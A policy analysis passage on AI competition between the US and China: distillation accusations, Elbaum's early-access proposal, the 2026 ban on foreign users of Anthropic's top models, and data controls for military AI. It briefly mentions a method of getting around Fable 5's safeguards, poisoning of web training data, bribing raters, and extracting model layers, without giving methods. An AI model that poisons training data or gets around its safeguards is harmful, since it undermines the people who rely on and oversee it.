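The agencies recommend that American developers look for unusual patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum, and share what they find with one another and with cloud companies. They also recommend that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. This is risky because a developer could wrongly suspect an honest customer and give them worse answers without telling them.

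Chinese officials reject the accusation. When US officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. That month China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Beijing also encourages distillation at home to make AI cheaper for manufacturers.

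#### How much distillation explains

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Moonshot denies building Kimi K3 by distillation.

The agencies' advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of them, including GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), came out too late to help with the original versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates, but then the list does little to explain how DeepSeek first caught up.

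Suppose a company collected 10 billion tokens of another model's output. That would be far too little to replace pretraining, since even Instella-MoE, a fairly small open-weight model, was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, about 700 times as many. But it would be plenty for the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason, write code and use tools. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the data would cost $250,000. Producing equally good examples without the other model could cost many times that.

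The accusation against Moonshot fits this reading. The agencies say the company trained Kimi K3 on a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and was unavailable for most of the rest of that month. By late July, the Trump administration was accusing Moonshot over K3. The company would have had about four weeks of access at most, which is long enough to improve a nearly finished model but not to build one.

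Distillation has therefore probably saved Chinese developers time and experiments in the last stages of training. They still had to pretrain large models themselves, which in 2026 still took more chips than any other part of training.

### Elbaum's argument for early military access

Elbaum (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, applies this problem to the US armed forces in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*. The Pentagon relies on the same frontier models that companies sell to the public. Copies on classified networks are safe from distillation, but rivals can distil the public versions. He argues that by the time the Pentagon has built a new model into its systems, an adversary may have one almost as good.

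Elbaum illustrates the savings by comparing a 2023 Stanford project that cost $600 with the $82,000 it cost to train Llama. The comparison is misleading because the $600 paid for the last step in improving Llama itself, which Meta had already trained. Llama was the student in the project, and an OpenAI model was the teacher.

He first proposes placing Pentagon staff inside the leading companies. If they saw a major advance coming, the government would negotiate a period of exclusive military use before the public release and pay the company for lost revenue. He points to a recent executive order under which companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access. He also proposes continually refining the models on new data from the places where US forces operate, with automatic tests to catch any loss of reliability.

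Whether early access helps depends on how fast each side puts models to use:

US lead = early access + rival's delay + rival's installation time − US installation time

Suppose a rival needs three months after a model's release to match it and three more to install the result. If the Pentagon takes three months to install the model without early access, it leads by three months. If it takes seven, as it did to replace Claude, the rival leads by one. Thirty days of early access would only eliminate the rival's lead, while cutting the installation time to three months would put the Pentagon three months ahead. Faster testing and approval would therefore help the Pentagon more than exclusive access, without requiring companies to hold back products.

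Exclusive access would also be hard to arrange. A company that delayed its best model for months could lose customers to a competitor that had not agreed to wait. Elbaum wants to solve this with a payment, but Anthropic alone spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, and its investors expect a return on that spending.

The argument is strongest for tasks that depend mainly on the general model's abilities, such as finding software flaws. Elbaum overstates it when he treats military predominance as a result of model supremacy. A rival that distils Claude learns nothing about the radar signature of an American aircraft. Elbaum partly recognises this in his second proposal, since data that only the military holds would make its models different from any a rival could distil.

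### The June 2026 ban on foreign users

A government can also restrict who may use a model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Such an order is possible because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States.

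Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find them too.

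The ban was short. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models marks a reversal*, called it a change of direction for an administration that had relaxed other AI controls. After two weeks, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported on July 1 that the Commerce Department was lifting the controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, still sees the order as an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

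The ban was poorly aimed as a measure against the PLA. Anthropic already refused Chinese customers, and those who still got access used proxies that conceal nationality. The ban mostly affected Americans and allies, including people who were using Mythos to repair software.

Limiting access to Mythos was useful because it gave defenders a head start, but a rule that shut out defenders as well wasted part of that head start. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April, and Fasano and colleagues judged in September that an open-weight model with similar abilities had arrived. In those five months, the selected organisations with access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. AISI tested the leading open-weight models in July and found them four to seven months behind on hacking. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing at the time, in *Open-Weight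 Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had made such restrictions pointless.

### The case for controlling data

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue that regulators should start with training data, because it determines what a system can do. They think controls on computing power and weights do not address the most important factor, since AI systems are distinctive in "what they learn (i.e., data), rather than how they learn". Neural networks date from the 1960s to the 1980s, and military AI runs on the same kinds of chips and software as other programs. Governments cannot restrict those parts without also restricting ordinary computing, and existing export controls already cover many of them.

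Their main worry is personal information. Companies train foundation models on text and pictures collected from the web or bought from data brokers. The same information can help an army watch people and choose targets. A 2024 US executive order restricts the sale of Americans' sensitive data to hostile countries, but it does not cover models that have already learned from such data. Developers cannot reliably remove the data from a trained model. In some experiments, attackers reconstructed a record by comparing the model before and after it had "unlearned" that record.

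Khlaaf and colleagues therefore propose to keep personal data out of commercial foundation models and to separate military AI from those models. They want armed forces to be able to trace all the data and labour behind a system, which nobody can do for a model trained on much of the web. An enemy could plant harmful examples on web pages that developers are likely to collect, or bribe someone who rates a model's answers. Khlaaf and colleagues also ask governments to assess whether military-only foundation models, built without commercial sources, would be more accurate and protect secrets better.

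The first part of their argument fits much of the published record, including EdgeRunner AI's language model and the Chinese and American radar models. These models rely more on their data and training tasks than on new network designs, so a rival would gain more from obtaining the data than from learning the method.

The argument is less convincing for frontier models. The transformer was a large advance in how networks learn, and developers now keep valuable details of reinforcement learning secret. Nothing public suggests that Mythos became good at finding software flaws because Anthropic had a secret archive that other companies lacked. Khlaaf and colleagues also go too far when they call debates over publishing weights futile on the grounds that attackers can extract a model's parameters through its public interface. The paper they cite, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*,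 describes extracting only a single layer.

Personal data in language models also looks less dangerous than the original records. Israel's Lavender system needed records of particular people's phones and contacts. A language model only occasionally memorizes such details about private individuals, and it mixes them with errors. A hostile state would get better data by buying location records from a broker or breaking into a phone company. Limiting those sales, which Khlaaf and colleagues also support, would probably protect people more than removing personal data from chatbots' training data.

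Cleaning that data would be difficult in any case. Software can find phone numbers and addresses in trillions of tokens, though it misses some. Names are harder because some have to stay in the data. An intelligence analyst, for example, needs a model that can identify the commander of the Chinese navy. Regulators would have to specify who counts as a public figure and for how long.

Governments already control some military data by classifying it, and US export law covers technical data about weapons. These rules don't restrict data that a government has published. For example, NUDT trained SARATR-X partly on radar images of military vehicles that DARPA had made public to encourage research.

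### What separation would cost

The Pentagon favors commercial models because it considers them better and available sooner. The staff who switched to GenAI.mil and the NSA officials who argued for keeping Mythos evidently agreed. To build a fully separate model of that quality, a government would have to pay for its own pretraining, experiments and specialists, and would still start years behind.

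A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues the opposite, that the United States should not outsource the foundations of its AI any more than those of its ships and weapons. It suggests government-led development or open-weight models designed for defence. The comparison with ships is a little awkward, since private companies build American warships too. But the Navy writes the requirements for its ships and can inspect them, and it can't do either in the same way with Claude or ChatGPT.

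An American open-weight model would be a compromise. The Pentagon could hold the weights, change them without asking the developer and stop worrying that a supplier might withdraw. Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how far such a model might lag, putting Amazon Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models. Six months would hardly matter for translating documents or writing orders, but it could be serious in a contest to find software flaws. This option would not satisfy Khlaaf and colleagues, because Amazon trains on sources that the Pentagon cannot trace.

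Full separation also has technical limits. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that a military-only model would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could see its outputs might extract information from it. Such a model would need trillions of tokens of text, more than any military archive is known to contain. Developers would have to take most of that text from the web, where an enemy can plant harmful examples.

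Khlaaf and Myers West add that the comparison should include the harm a failure could cause. If armed forces accept weaker safety standards to adopt commercial models quickly, adversaries may exploit the flaws and leave the country less secure than if it had moved more slowly. That risk is greatest in systems that choose targets or control weapons. A separate, fully traceable model is also most feasible for these systems, because their networks can be small and the military supplies much of the data. For office work, a separate model is unlikely to justify losing access to the best models.

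### Which systems each restriction would affect

The table shows estimates of how much each restriction would hold back another state's military if a government could enforce it. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above, not measurements.

| Restriction | Language models for intelligence and staff work | Models that find software flaws | Satellite, radar and radio models | Drone and aircraft control |
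|---|---|---|---|---|
| End open-weight releases | Large, but only if Chinese developers stop too | Large, on the same condition | Small: a state can train its own | Small: the networks are tiny |
| Prevent theft of weights | Moderate: open-weight models are a substitute | Large, above all for unreleased models | Large for models trained on secret data | Moderate: enemies recover crashed drones |
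| Block distillation of closed models | Moderate: slows the later stages of training | Moderate, for the same reason | Small: developers can use their own teacher models | Small |
| Bar foreign users | Small: similar models are available | Large for a few months | Almost none | Almost none |
| Protect military data | Moderate: matters for dialects and secret reports | Small: most software is public | Large: labelled images and recordings are scarce | Large for simulators and images of targets |
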